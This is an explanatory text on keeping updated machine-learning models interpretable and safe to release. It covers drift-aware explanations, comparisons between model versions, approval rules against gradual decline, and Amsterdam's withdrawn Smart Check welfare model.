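Here S is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the result of knowing only those features. The result can be the score of a single claim or how much the whole model reduces the error. In both cases, the values assigned to the features add up to the difference between the result with every feature known and the result with none known.

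For an additive model, the order in which the program fills in the features makes no difference. If the program uses a feature's average contribution until it fills in the real one, the Shapley value is the height of the feature's curve once the curve is shifted to average zero. In version 1, for example, several address changes have a Shapley value of +1.08 when 10% of claimants have moved that often. In a model that combines features, the effect of filling in one feature depends on which others are already filled in, so the formula averages over all possible orders. The 17 features of the French benefits model have about 356 trillion orders. For an opaque model of that size, a program has to average over a random sample of them.

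The program also has to fill in values for the features it withholds from the model, and how it does this can change the result. In *iSAGE*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) trained a model on artificial loan data in which applicants who earned more than 75,000 received no commission. When the program filled in commissions without regard to salary, commission appeared important. Commission had almost no importance when the program used only values that fitted the applicant's salary, because salary already contained the same information. The first method can produce unrealistic applicants, such as high earners with commissions, but it was more helpful here for a maintainer who wants to know which features the model uses, because it showed that the model had come to rely on commission.

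A partial dependence curve adds the direction of an effect. The program sets the income on every claim to the same value u, averages the scores, and repeats this for other values:

PD(u) = (1/n) × [ f(u, rest of claim 1) + … + f(u, rest of claim n) ]

In this formula, f is the model's score and n is the number of claims. The result looks like the income curve of an EBM, but a maintainer can draw it for any model. It has a similar problem with unrealistic cases, such as a high salary for a claimant with no job.

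### Running estimates

A maintainer could recompute all this after every new case, but on a fast stream there is no time for it, and the old cases may no longer exist. Incremental methods keep a running estimate instead:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest measurement

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the newest case. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to permutation importance. For each new labelled case, the program compares the model's error with the error it would have made if one feature's value had been replaced with the value from an earlier case.

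Suppose an official finds the new claimant's claim incorrect. Version 1 gave her a score of 0.27, an error of 0.73. With the address history of someone who had not moved, she would have scored 0.10, an error of 0.90. The difference, 0.17, is the latest measurement for address changes. If the old estimate was 0.030 and α is 0.01, the new estimate is 0.0314.

With a large α, the estimate reacts quickly but is less stable. Fumagalli and colleagues found values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable. If a feature's importance suddenly changes, the estimate gets halfway to the new value after about 69 cases with an α of 0.01, and after about 693 cases with an α of 0.001. The random variation in the slower estimate is only about a third as large, provided the individual measurements are independent. At the rate of Toeslagen's childcare checks, the slower estimate would have taken almost two months to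 get halfway.

These running estimates can reveal a change in a model that doesn't show up in its accuracy. In a well-known dataset of electricity prices, one feature has no values for roughly the first 20,000 cases. When the values began to arrive, the model came to rely on them, but its accuracy didn't visibly change. In another test on the same dataset, Fumagalli and colleagues swapped the most important feature with a random one. The estimate then went wrong if the program drew values from all earlier cases with equal probability, but stayed close to the recomputed figures if it favoured recent cases.

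iSAGE uses the same update formula for Shapley values. For each new case, it adds the features one at a time in a random order and measures how much each reduces the error. Muschalik and colleagues compared iSAGE with repeated recomputation over the last 1,000 cases, using artificial streams for which they had calculated reference values. On streams that changed often, the mean squared error was 0.038 for iSAGE and 0.420 for recomputation, even though recomputation used 20 times as many model evaluations. On streams that changed rarely, the errors were 0.013 and 0.078. Recomputation sometimes reached the new values sooner, but during a change it gave outdated cases as much weight as new ones.

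*iPDP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) computes a curve for each new case and blends it into the running partial dependence curve. The paper distinguishes real drift, in which the relation between features and outcome changes, from virtual drift, in which only the features change. Real drift should alter the curve's shape. Virtual drift, such as inflation that raises everyone's income, can leave the shape the same, but the curve has to extend to claimants' new incomes.

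Running estimates average measurements from successive versions of a model, so just after a large update they describe a mixture of old and new versions rather than any model the agency has used. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is limited by how much the earlier versions differ from the current one, so it stays small for a model that changes a little with each case. An agency that replaces its model twice a year should restart the estimate at each release or recompute it on a fixed set of claims.

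### Explanations that go out of date

An agency can't so easily update an explanation it has already given to a claimant, because she may have acted on it. This is a particular problem for counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to a case that would have led to a different result. Take a claimant with all three features of the invented model, who scores 0.38 under both versions, above the threshold of 0.20 for a check. Under version 1, she would have scored 0.15 and avoided the check if she had not moved several times. Under version 2, the same change would lower her score only to 0.25, so she would still be checked. A steady income would now bring her below the threshold, to 0.17, although under version 1 it would have left her at 0.27.

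Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, measured how many such explanations still work after a model learns from new data. They trained models on 1,000 artificial cases and produced explanations with RobX, a method meant to make them withstand changes to the model. The models then learned from 2,000 more cases while the data gradually changed. The table gives the share of explanations that still led to the desired result at the end, with and without a simple repair.

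| Stream | Model | Valid without repair | Valid with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane | Logistic regression | 29% | 100% |
| Rotating Hyperplane | Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 35% | 100% |
| Sine | Logistic regression | 75% | 100% |
| Sine | Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 71% | 99% |
| SEA | Logistic regression | 100% | 100% |
| SEA | Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 99% | 100% |

Whether an explanation survives depends on the drift, which the researchers controlled. A card company might receive 2,000 labelled cases within minutes, while Toeslagen would have needed more than five months. A real agency therefore can't use the figures to predict how long its explanations will last. It can conclude only that even explanations designed to be robust may fail.

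The repair works in small steps. After every ten new cases, the program runs the current model on each stored explanation. If the original case now gets the desired result anyway, the program retires the explanation. If the explanation no longer leads to that result, or the model gives the result a probability below 0.6, the program moves the explanation a short distance in the direction

2 × correction + 1 × pull towards the original case

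The table shows the version in which the correction points towards recent cases that actually had the desired outcome. A more complex version also tests which small changes raise the model's confidence, but it did slightly worse with the trees.

Repaired explanations require larger changes than explanations found by looking up the nearest case that currently gets the desired result. On the Rotating Hyperplane stream with logistic regression, the average distance from the original case was 0.57 for repaired explanations and 0.29 for looked-up ones, which were also always valid. In a test with trees, looking up new cases eight times took 0.05 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for 200 rounds of repair. However, the looked-up explanations were less plausible. Only 51% of the recent cases closest to them had actually had the desired outcome, compared with 92% for the repaired ones. Repair therefore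 makes most sense when plausibility is important and the original method is slow, as with RobX, which took 8.4 seconds for a single run.

Neither method helps a borrower who has spent six months following the advice she got in January, and the lender still has to decide whether to honour that advice.

### Breaking down one update

An up-to-date explanation of version 2 does not tell the new claimant why her score has fallen from 0.27 to 0.17. For that, the agency has to compare the versions term by term. If b is the starting value, w a weight and x the value of a feature, the change in her log-odds is

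change = (b₂ − b₁) + sum over the features of (w₂ − w₁) × x

| Contribution to her log-odds | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (baseline) | −3.0 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| Claim is new | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Several address changes | +1.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Income changed recently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

This breakdown is exact. The weight for a recent income change has more than doubled, but that makes no difference to her because her income has not changed. The first two changes cancel out, so the whole fall comes from the lower weight for address changes.

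Even an exact breakdown depends partly on how the developers coded the features. Suppose they had recorded whether a claim is existing instead of whether it is new. The starting value would be −2.2 in both versions, and the weight for an existing claim would go from −0.8 to −1.0. Every claim would get the same score as under the original coding, but the first two rows of her breakdown would show no change. Maintainers who want to compare breakdowns over several updates should therefore keep the coding the same.

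### When the claimant has changed too

Now suppose her income has changed by the time version 2 scores her. Her total is −0.5 and her score is 0.38. The first three rows of the table stay the same, but the last row rises from 0 to 1.1. This term is the product of a weight and a feature, and both have changed, so the agency has to decide how much of the 1.1 to attribute to the change in the model and how much to the change in her income.

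If the model changes first, the weight rises from 0.5 to 1.1 while her income is still steady, which has no effect. Her income then changes and adds the full 1.1. If her income changes first, it adds 0.5 at the old weight, and the update then adds 0.6. An even-handed split takes the average of the two orders:

w₂x₂ − w₁x₁ = (w₂ − w₁) × (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₂ − x₁) × (w₁ + w₂)/2

1.1 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.3 + 0.8

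The model contributes 0.3 and her circumstances contribute 0.8. These are Shapley values, with the model and her circumstances as the two players.

The even-handed split is a convention. There are good reasons to choose it, since it treats both factors alike and its parts add up to the total, but nothing in the model or the data makes it the correct one. Including the other rows, her log-odds have risen by 0.5 in all. Counting the update first gives −0.6 for the update and +1.1 for her circumstances. Counting her circumstances first gives +0.5 for them and no net effect for the update. The even-handed split averages these results, giving −0.3 for the update and +0.8 for her circumstances. On the same facts, the agency could tell her that the update lowered her log-odds by 0.6, by 0.3 or not at all.

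The scores themselves do not depend on any convention. With her old circumstances, she scores 0.27 under version 1 and 0.17 under version 2, and with her new ones she scores 0.38 under both. An official would therefore now check her claim whichever version the agency used, which is probably what she most wants to know.

### Comparing versions that nobody can read

A neural network has no short table of weights to subtract, so maintainers must approximate. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) defines a surrogate model as an interpretable model that approximates a complex one. A maintainer could build a surrogate for each version and compare the two, but the comparison can mislead when the update is small. If each surrogate matches its version on 95% of cases and the versions differ on only 5%, many of the differences between the surrogates may come from approximation errors rather than from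 the update.

Building a surrogate of the difference is more direct. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, run both versions of the model on the same cases and label each case 1 if the versions disagree and 0 if they agree. They then train a decision tree to predict this label and turn every branch that ends in disagreement into a rule.

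The invented model is small enough to get a perfect result. At the threshold of 0.20, the update changed the decision for three of the eight possible kinds of claim, which are those with exactly two of the three features. New claims with several address changes no longer lead to a check, nor do existing claims with several address changes and a recent income change. New claims with a recent income change now do. A maintainer would be unlikely to guess this pattern from the weights.

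For larger models, the quality of the rules depends heavily on the kind of change. Rida and colleagues trained one random forest on earlier cases from the electricity data and another on those cases plus later ones that they had altered. The table gives their averages over ten runs, with each leaf of the tree covering at least 1% of the training cases.

| Alteration to the later cases | Disagreements found | Correct among those flagged | Number of rules |
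|---|---|---|---|
| Slight random noise | 25% | 52% | 2 |
| Shuffled feature values | 51% | 57% | 30 |
| Large fixed shift | 82% | 86% | 7.5 |

The method works well for an abrupt shift, which a maintainer might have noticed anyway. After slight noise, it misses three-quarters of the disagreements. For the shuffled values, the published accuracy figures imply that the forests disagreed on nearly half of all cases, so flagging cases at random would have been right almost as often as the method. With smaller leaves, the method found up to 40% of the disagreements caused by noise, but it needed about 32 rules.

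Selections can also change even if nobody updates the model, because different people apply. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and uses Shapley values to divide a change in its average prediction among changes in the population, such as a rise in the share of applicants who have a job. It defines the groups within the population by the splits in a decision tree. If the model is a forest, it tries each tree and chooses the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained.

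In one example, a forest of 100 trees predicted whether breast tumours were malignant. The average prediction was 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. The best tree left 0.4% of this fall unexplained and the worst left 31.2%. According to the best tree, most of the fall came from a single change in the appearance of the cell nuclei. A benefit agency could use the same method to check whether a rise in selections comes from a change in its claimants before it blames an update.

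### Finding the source of the drift

Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm without saying which features are responsible. Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, present one that names them, called TRIPODD. It compares a window of older labelled cases with a window of newer ones. For each feature k, the program measures how much the model's error falls when it adds k to a set S of other features. It does this in both windows and looks for the set with the largest difference:

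d(k) = largest value over all sets S of | fall in error in the old window − fall in error in the new window |

To find out how large d(k) could be by chance, the program mixes the cases from both windows and repeats the calculation 100 times. If the real difference for any feature is larger than almost all the differences calculated from the mixed cases, the program reports drift and names that feature.

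In two artificial datasets with three and four features, TRIPODD identified exactly the features involved in the drift. Two older methods that use only the features' distributions found none of them in one of the datasets. On seven artificial classification streams, TRIPODD detected between 80% and 100% of the drifts, and between 70% and 100% of its alarms were correct. On a stream where the model predicted a quantity instead of a category, 60% of the alarms were false. The method also needs many labels. Panda and colleagues mostly used windows of 1,000 cases, which would have taken Toeslagen nearly three months to fill.

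Knowing which feature has changed does not tell developers what caused the change. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) includes time as a variable in a causal graph, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Drift enters the system at the variables with an arrow directly from time. In the paper's example, a timer switches off a sprinkler in the evening and the street dries. Both the sprinkler and the street have changed, but the arrow from time leads to the sprinkler, so someone would have to intervene there.

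They tested a program that draws such graphs, using artificial data modelled on real records, with changes they had introduced themselves. When more women entered technical jobs, the program linked time to occupation in nine of ten runs. When inflation affected three financial variables, it linked time to all three in eight of ten. When a school gave girls extra support, it found the right variable every time, although it had correctly recovered only 8 of the 26 arrows in the original student data. The program can apparently locate a strong, sudden change even when most of the graph is wrong, so a maintainer should not rely on the other arrows.

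A causal graph could help explain why the weight for address changes fell in the invented model. A software fault that miscounts address changes should produce an arrow from time to that feature. A real fall in mistakes among people who move would produce an arrow from time to the label, but so would a change in how officials record mistakes. To tell the last two causes apart, the agency could ask the same officials to recheck a random sample of claims from before and after the weight fell, using the same rules throughout.

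### Hatherley's argument

Hatherley argues that ordinary post-hoc explanations cannot remove update opacity because they describe only the current version of a model. A doctor who sees which symptoms led to today's diagnosis does not learn why an earlier version gave a different diagnosis for the same symptoms.

People learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people's joint performance with a system dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as they adjusted. A doctor who gets conflicting results before and after an update has to choose between them, and may trust the later one just because it is later. If two hospitals update their copies of a system separately, she may get conflicting results on the same day.

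One objection is that this argument applies a double standard. Experts change their minds without telling their colleagues, and medical guidelines change for reasons that many doctors never learn. Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, frequent changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But he gives several reasons to worry more about machines. A colleague can ask an expert why her advice has changed. Experts are also less likely than models to change their answers dramatically in response to a little new information. People tend to defer to automated advice, and one system can affect millions of decisions.

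The point about scale is hard to dispute, but the point about being able to ask an expert why she changed her mind is weaker than it looks. Her explanation may be a rationalisation. Nobody can find out how a doctor would have judged today's case in January, but a developer can run the case through a saved copy of the January model.

Hatherley proposes that researchers develop bi-factual explanations, which compare two actual outcomes. For example, one might explain why a model's January version gave one patient a certain diagnosis and its June version gave a similar patient another. Counterfactual explanations instead compare an actual outcome with a hypothetical one, such as the loan an applicant would have received with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

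He expects these explanations to share the weaknesses of other post-hoc methods. They would only approximate the change in the system's reasoning, might make users overconfident, and would give busy people more to read. He also discusses update cards and compatibility scores, but finds that these have limits too. He concludes that, until something better exists, interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions.

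The approximation is more serious for some models than for others. The agency's breakdown of −0.2, +0.2 and −0.6 is an exact bi-factual explanation. For an opaque model, a developer could estimate Shapley values for both versions and subtract them, but the errors would accumulate. If a feature's value is 1.2 in the old version and 1.1 in the new, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.1, the difference is −0.1 with a standard error of 0.14, so the developer could not be confident that the value had fallen.

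### Does the argument hold for developers?

Hatherley defines update opacity by what human experts can say about a model after inspecting it, but the harms he describes mostly affect users. A doctor normally sees one version at a time and cannot choose which. A developer who has kept the old version can run both versions on the same 10,000 claims and get an exact list of every claim whose score changed.

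She can also experiment. Suppose an update combined new training data with new software for counting address changes, and the share of claims selected rose from 5% to 8%. She trains one model using the new data and the old software, and another using the old data and the new software, and gets the following shares.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old training data | 5.0% | 6.0% |
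| New training data | 5.5% | 8.0% |

The new data alone adds 0.5 percentage points, and the new software alone adds 1.0. The other 1.5 points appear only when the two are combined. Splitting those 1.5 points equally would attribute a total of 1.25 points to the data and 1.75 to the software, but the table is more useful because the developer can see from it that they should look at how the new software processes the new claims.

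She should also retrain the old version on the old data with a different random seed. If this moves about as many claims as the update did, chance may account for most of the update's changes, since training can return a different member of the Rashomon set each time. She would then be wasting effort if she looked for a meaning in each change.

The argument, then, is strictly true of large models but matters much less in practice for their developers. A developer may establish that new training data moved a claim above the threshold, but she still can't tell by inspection how changes to millions of parameters produced that result. She may not need to know this to decide whether to withdraw an update. She mainly needs to know which claims the update affects, which part of it caused the changes and whether the new scores are better.

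But her experiments cover only the claims she runs. If an update changes how an opaque model treats a rare kind of claim, she will not find out unless her 10,000 claims include one of that kind. With a scorecard, she can calculate the change for any claim, including one that no one has ever made.

The advantage also depends on access to the old versions, which Toeslagen's developers no longer had for the model's early years. A hospital that buys a commercial model may have its own maintainers, but if the supplier replaces the model remotely and provides only the latest version, those maintainers are in much the same position as the doctor.

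Even with access, it is uncertain how much these methods help people in practice. Rida and colleagues judged how readable their rules were by their number and length, without asking anyone to use them. Fumagalli and colleagues call for experiments with people, and Muschalik and colleagues want researchers to study how users deal with explanations that keep changing. A useful experiment would give maintainers two versions of a model, one with a planted fault, and measure whether the explanations helped them find the fault sooner than a plain list of changed scores did.

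## Testing and limiting updates before release

If a developer compares the old and new versions of a model before the release, she can still stop the update.

### From drift alarm to rollback

Last month, officials at the invented agency checked 400 claims with an average score of 0.30, so version 1 had predicted about 120 errors. They found only 90. Chance alone would move the total by more than 18 in only about one month out of twenty, so a monitoring program raises a drift alarm over the shortfall of 30.

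The maintainer first looks for a fault in the data, because a model retrained on miscounted address changes will learn the miscount. If she finds none, she trains a candidate version without the checked claims from the last two months. She then tests it on those claims to see how well it works under current conditions.

She also runs the candidate on a fixed set of 1,000 reference claims whose labels several officials have confirmed. The claims stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the model. The set can include rare kinds of claim, such as those from foster families, that might not turn up in two months. But it goes out of date when the benefit rules change, and it becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose she tests 20 candidates that are each right about 90% of claims in general and make their mistakes independently. The best score on the reference set will typically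 be about 92%, purely by chance. She should therefore use the reference set to find out what an update changes, and fresh claims to decide whether it is an improvement.

Next she compares the errors for each group of claimants, since a candidate that is better overall may be worse for some groups. Error rates for small groups are unreliable. If the candidate is wrong about 10 of a group's 40 test claims, its error rate of 25% has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. She may have to combine several months of data or ask officials to check extra claims from that group at random.

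In silent running, the candidate scores every new claim as it arrives, but only version 1's scores determine which claims officials check. The maintainer can see how many people the candidate would select, and who they are, before any labels arrive. She can also catch faults that occur only in the live system, such as a feature that arrives empty. But officials don't check the claims that only the candidate selects, so nobody learns whether those selections are right. The agency therefore has to check a random sample of the claims on which the two versions disagree.

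In a staged release, the candidate makes the selections for a random 5% of claims, then 25%, and finally all of them. The comparison is fair because both versions run in the same months and with the same officials. The drawback is that identical cases can get different results on the same day, as with the two hospitals that Hatherley describes.

If the results cross a limit the agency set beforehand, the maintainer rolls back to version 1. She needs its weights, its threshold and its software for preparing features, because restoring the weights alone could create an untested combination. A rollback can't undo the weeks a family has already waited for its money. The labels from claims that the withdrawn version selected also remain in the data, so she should mark them before the next training run. After a benefit reform, version 1 may no longer be usable, in which case the agency will need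 another fallback, such as random checks.

### New errors and the compatibility score

Comparing the accuracy of two versions doesn't show how many individual results an update reverses. For example, if version 1 gets 900 of the 1,000 reference claims right and the candidate gets 920 right, the difference of 20 doesn't show how many claims the candidate gets wrong that version 1 got right.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
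|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Version 1 wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The candidate corrects 50 old errors and makes 30 new ones. The compatibility score, which Hatherley takes from the 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = right in both versions / right in the old version = 870 / 900 = 96.7%

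This score is less impressive than it looks, because two versions with these accuracies must both be right about at least 820 of the claims and so could not have scored below 91.1%.

New errors matter most to people who have learned when to rely on the model. The users in the study by Bansal and colleagues had learned this, and their results got worse for a time after an update. Even a more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions at first. A loan officer who has stopped double-checking the model's results for salaried customers will miss most of the 30 new errors if they concern such customers. A DWP employee who never sees a score has no such habit. Hatherley concludes that developers should not judge an update by the model's performance alone, because the outcome depends on how people and the model work together.

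The score can also hide a serious failure when bad outcomes are rare. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims are incorrect, and version 1 finds 30 of them and clears 870 of the 950 correct claims. A new version that never flags any claim would be right about 950 claims, and its compatibility score would again be 870 / 900, or 96.7%. The maintainer should calculate the score separately for incorrect and correct claims, which in this case gives 0% and 100%.

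Developers can raise compatibility during training by adding an extra penalty for mistakes on cases that the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old version got right

If λ is 1, mistakes on those cases count double. The candidate then makes fewer new errors but may correct fewer old ones. The method also depends on correct labels. At Toeslagen, the cases the model "got right" included claims that caseworkers had wrongly rejected, and an extra penalty would have made it harder for later versions to depart from those decisions.

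### How acceptable updates can add up to a worse model

A model can get steadily worse even if every update passes its test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this bio-creep in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The term comes from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. Their paper covers medical software that companies might update under rules the US Food and Drug Administration approved in advance.

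They count an update as acceptable if it is not much worse on any measure of performance and is better on at least one. If m stands for the measures, with higher values being better, and ε for the loss allowed on each, the rule is

m(new) ≥ m(old) − ε for every measure, and m(new) > m(old) for at least one

One example is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. In its evaluation, it recognised 87% of the blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the other scans. Suppose the allowed loss is 2 percentage points per update, and five updates in a row each lose 1.5 points on blockages and gain 0.5 on the other scans. Each update is acceptable compared with the previous version, but after all five the program finds only 79.5% of the blockages.

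This can happen even if every test gives the right answer, and lucky test results make it worse. If a company proposes an unacceptable version every month and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 71% chance that at least one passes within two years. Feng and colleagues do not assume that companies will propose only improvements. Companies have profited from changing a product without improving it, for example by selling it as new or making it harder for competitors to compare their own products with it.

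The simplest approval rule tests each candidate against the current version, which allows the decline in the example. Another rule tests it against the first version. That would stop the second ContaCT update, which lowers detection to 84%, but it doesn't protect later gains. If the program had improved to 92%, an update that lowered detection to 85.5% could still pass. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules like these.

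They also designed two stricter rules, which limit bad approvals over the whole series of tests rather than in each test separately. Both combine alpha-investing, group-sequential testing and gate-keeping. Alpha-investing sets a total tolerated chance of error. Each test uses up part of it, and a successful approval restores some. Group-sequential testing lets a company look at accumulating data at planned times without giving a bad candidate extra chances to pass. Gate-keeping orders the comparisons, so a candidate must pass one before it can be tested on the next. In the simulations, these rules controlled bio-creep without making it much harder for real improvements to pass.

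An agency can use a cruder version. If it accepts a 5% chance of approving at least one bad update among its next ten, it can allow each test a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%. It then needs nearly twice as many labels per test to recognise real improvements as reliably as before.

The stricter rules' guarantees hold only under demanding conditions. Feng and colleagues assume that the population and data source stay the same, and that the test cases represent current patients. They also test candidates only on newly collected cases, which avoids overusing the reference set. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such procedures control errors only if all the data come from the same distribution, and looks for rules that still work when the distribution shifts, since such drift is often the reason for an update.

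Labels may also arrive too late. Feng and colleagues also give the example of a blood test for early cancer, for which the label is a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. A company that updated the test every month could release 30 versions before it had complete labels for the first month's patients. The test result may also influence which patients doctors examine, and so which cancers they find.

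### Continuous recalibration with a guaranteed limit

A model that adjusts after every case leaves its developers no time to test each version separately. They can instead choose an updating rule that mathematically limits how much worse the adjustments can make the model. One such rule keeps the original model running as one of several candidates and blends their scores.

Suppose the agency runs version 1, a copy that adds 0.7 to every log-odds total and a copy that subtracts 0.7. It gives them starting weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The new claimant with several address changes then gets a blended score of

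0.50 × 0.27 + 0.25 × 0.43 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.28

After each outcome, the program multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability the candidate gave that outcome. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If her claim is incorrect, the weights become 0.48, 0.38 and 0.14. If many more claims than expected are incorrect, the copy with higher scores soon has most of the weight and the blended scores rise.

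The limit follows from the way the weights change. The probability that the blend gives to a whole series of outcomes is the weighted average of the probabilities that the three candidates give to it. It is therefore at least half the probability under version 1. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, so

total penalty of the blend ≤ total penalty of version 1 + ln 2

Since ln 2 is 0.69, the blend's average penalty over 10,000 claims can exceed version 1's by at most 0.00007 per claim. By the same reasoning, its total penalty can exceed either copy's by at most ln 4, or 1.39. If the error rate has changed and one of the copies fits the new rate, the agency gets nearly all of that copy's benefit without having to know in advance which copy it would be.

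Unlike the approval rules, this proof doesn't require a stable population, but it does require each claim's label to arrive before the program scores the next claim. If 400 other claims come in before officials finish checking one, the agency can rotate among 401 separate sets of weights, so that each set gets its label before it scores another claim. But this makes the limit 401 times as large, or about 278, which is 0.028 per claim over 10,000 claims. That is no longer negligible when the average penalty is about 0.2.

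The guarantee covers only claims with labels, so if officials check only high-scoring claims, it doesn't cover the low-scoring ones. It also doesn't correct biased labels. If officials reject claims too readily, the blend will predict those rejections almost as well as version 1, or better, and the claimants may be no better off. The limit applies to the total penalty, so scores for a small group can get much worse if scores for everyone else improve. The agency still has to check the results for each group and watch how many claims cross the threshold.

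The guarantee is relative to the best single candidate over the whole period. A candidate that predicts badly for a year loses almost all its weight, and the program may need a long time to restore it when conditions change. Developers can give every candidate a small minimum weight, which makes the program react faster but weakens the guarantee slightly.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model extensively before using it and still withdrew it after one pilot. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, a decision caseworkers had previously made. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), so people could read its score as a sum of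 separate contributions. Lighthouse Reports' journalistic analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, says that the model used 15 features and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The features included an applicant's assets and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age.

The city retrained Smart Check once before the pilot. Although the model did not learn continuously, that update went through several of the steps an agency would need for a self-learning model.

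The first test, in May 2022, resembled silent running. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports also published the original model's rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The table shows the first two comparisons as numbers of people.

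| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Each row corresponds to a different definition of fairness. The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the third definition and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose the second definition because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. An imperfect model cannot satisfy all such definitions when one group has more applications that need investigating, so Lighthouse Reports is partly right to call trade-offs between them mathematically guaranteed. But a more accurate model can make fewer mistakes in both groups, so reducing one gap does not always widen another.

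The city then reweighted the training cases. Among applicants whose cases had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining applicants, it did the reverse. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants needed investigation. Giving each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 would make both sets count as about 50. With corresponding weights for everyone else, the two groups look equally risky in training, so features that happen to reveal nationality are less useful for the model's predictions.

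After this update, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. But full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, were now at an even greater disadvantage. The city had not tested for parenthood. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a pilot on real applicants.

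Published accounts give different dates for the pilot. Pulitzer Center gives March 2023 as the planned start, Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry for Smart Check, gives April to July. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, and the project history on openresearch.amsterdam both give April to August. April to August is the most likely, because Çapkurt's account draws on the city's final evaluation of December 2023, whereas the register describes a pilot that had not yet finished.

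Smart Check scored 1,582 applications during the pilot and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Staff then used a checklist to decide whether each flagged application needed investigation. The model was more likely to flag Dutch applicants wrongly than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to flag women wrongly than men. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the first test. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern as the pilot when the city examined their earlier selections. Because staff decided which of the pilot's flags were wrong, their judgments may account for part of the reversal.

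Sources also disagree about how well the model performed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mainly led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. The model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not see which of the same 1,582 applications they would have chosen. If caseworkers had made their own selection from a random part of those applications, the city could have compared the two methods directly.

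The model probably flagged so many people because more than half of its training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. If 7% was close to the true share, the model's log-odds were about 2.6 too high, and a score of 0.56 meant only about a 9% chance that an applicant needed investigation. To flag only applicants who were more likely than not to need it, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.93. This calculation assumes that the features had the same relation to the outcome among the training cases as among applicants in general, which is doubtful because the training cases came from earlier selections. Still, the city could have noticed the high number of flags by running the final version on current applications for a few weeks without acting on the results.

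Raising the threshold might not have removed the new bias, but some of that bias may have been due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a difference of 22% would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A model that treated women and men alike would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The pilot was much too small to test a warning from the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who had told the city that the model could treat particular combinations unfairly, such as women with a migration background, even if the overall figures looked equal.

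Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not exclude discrimination with certainty. The city council approved his decision in April 2024, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024. Çapkurt objects that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, so the city should have asked how much was acceptable. Such a limit would have worked like the allowed loss in the rules of Feng and colleagues. If the model wrongly flags about 13% of each of two equally large groups, the city needs roughly 10,000 applications to measure the gap between them to within 1.3 percentage points. At the pilot's pace, that would have taken more than two years, while Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year.

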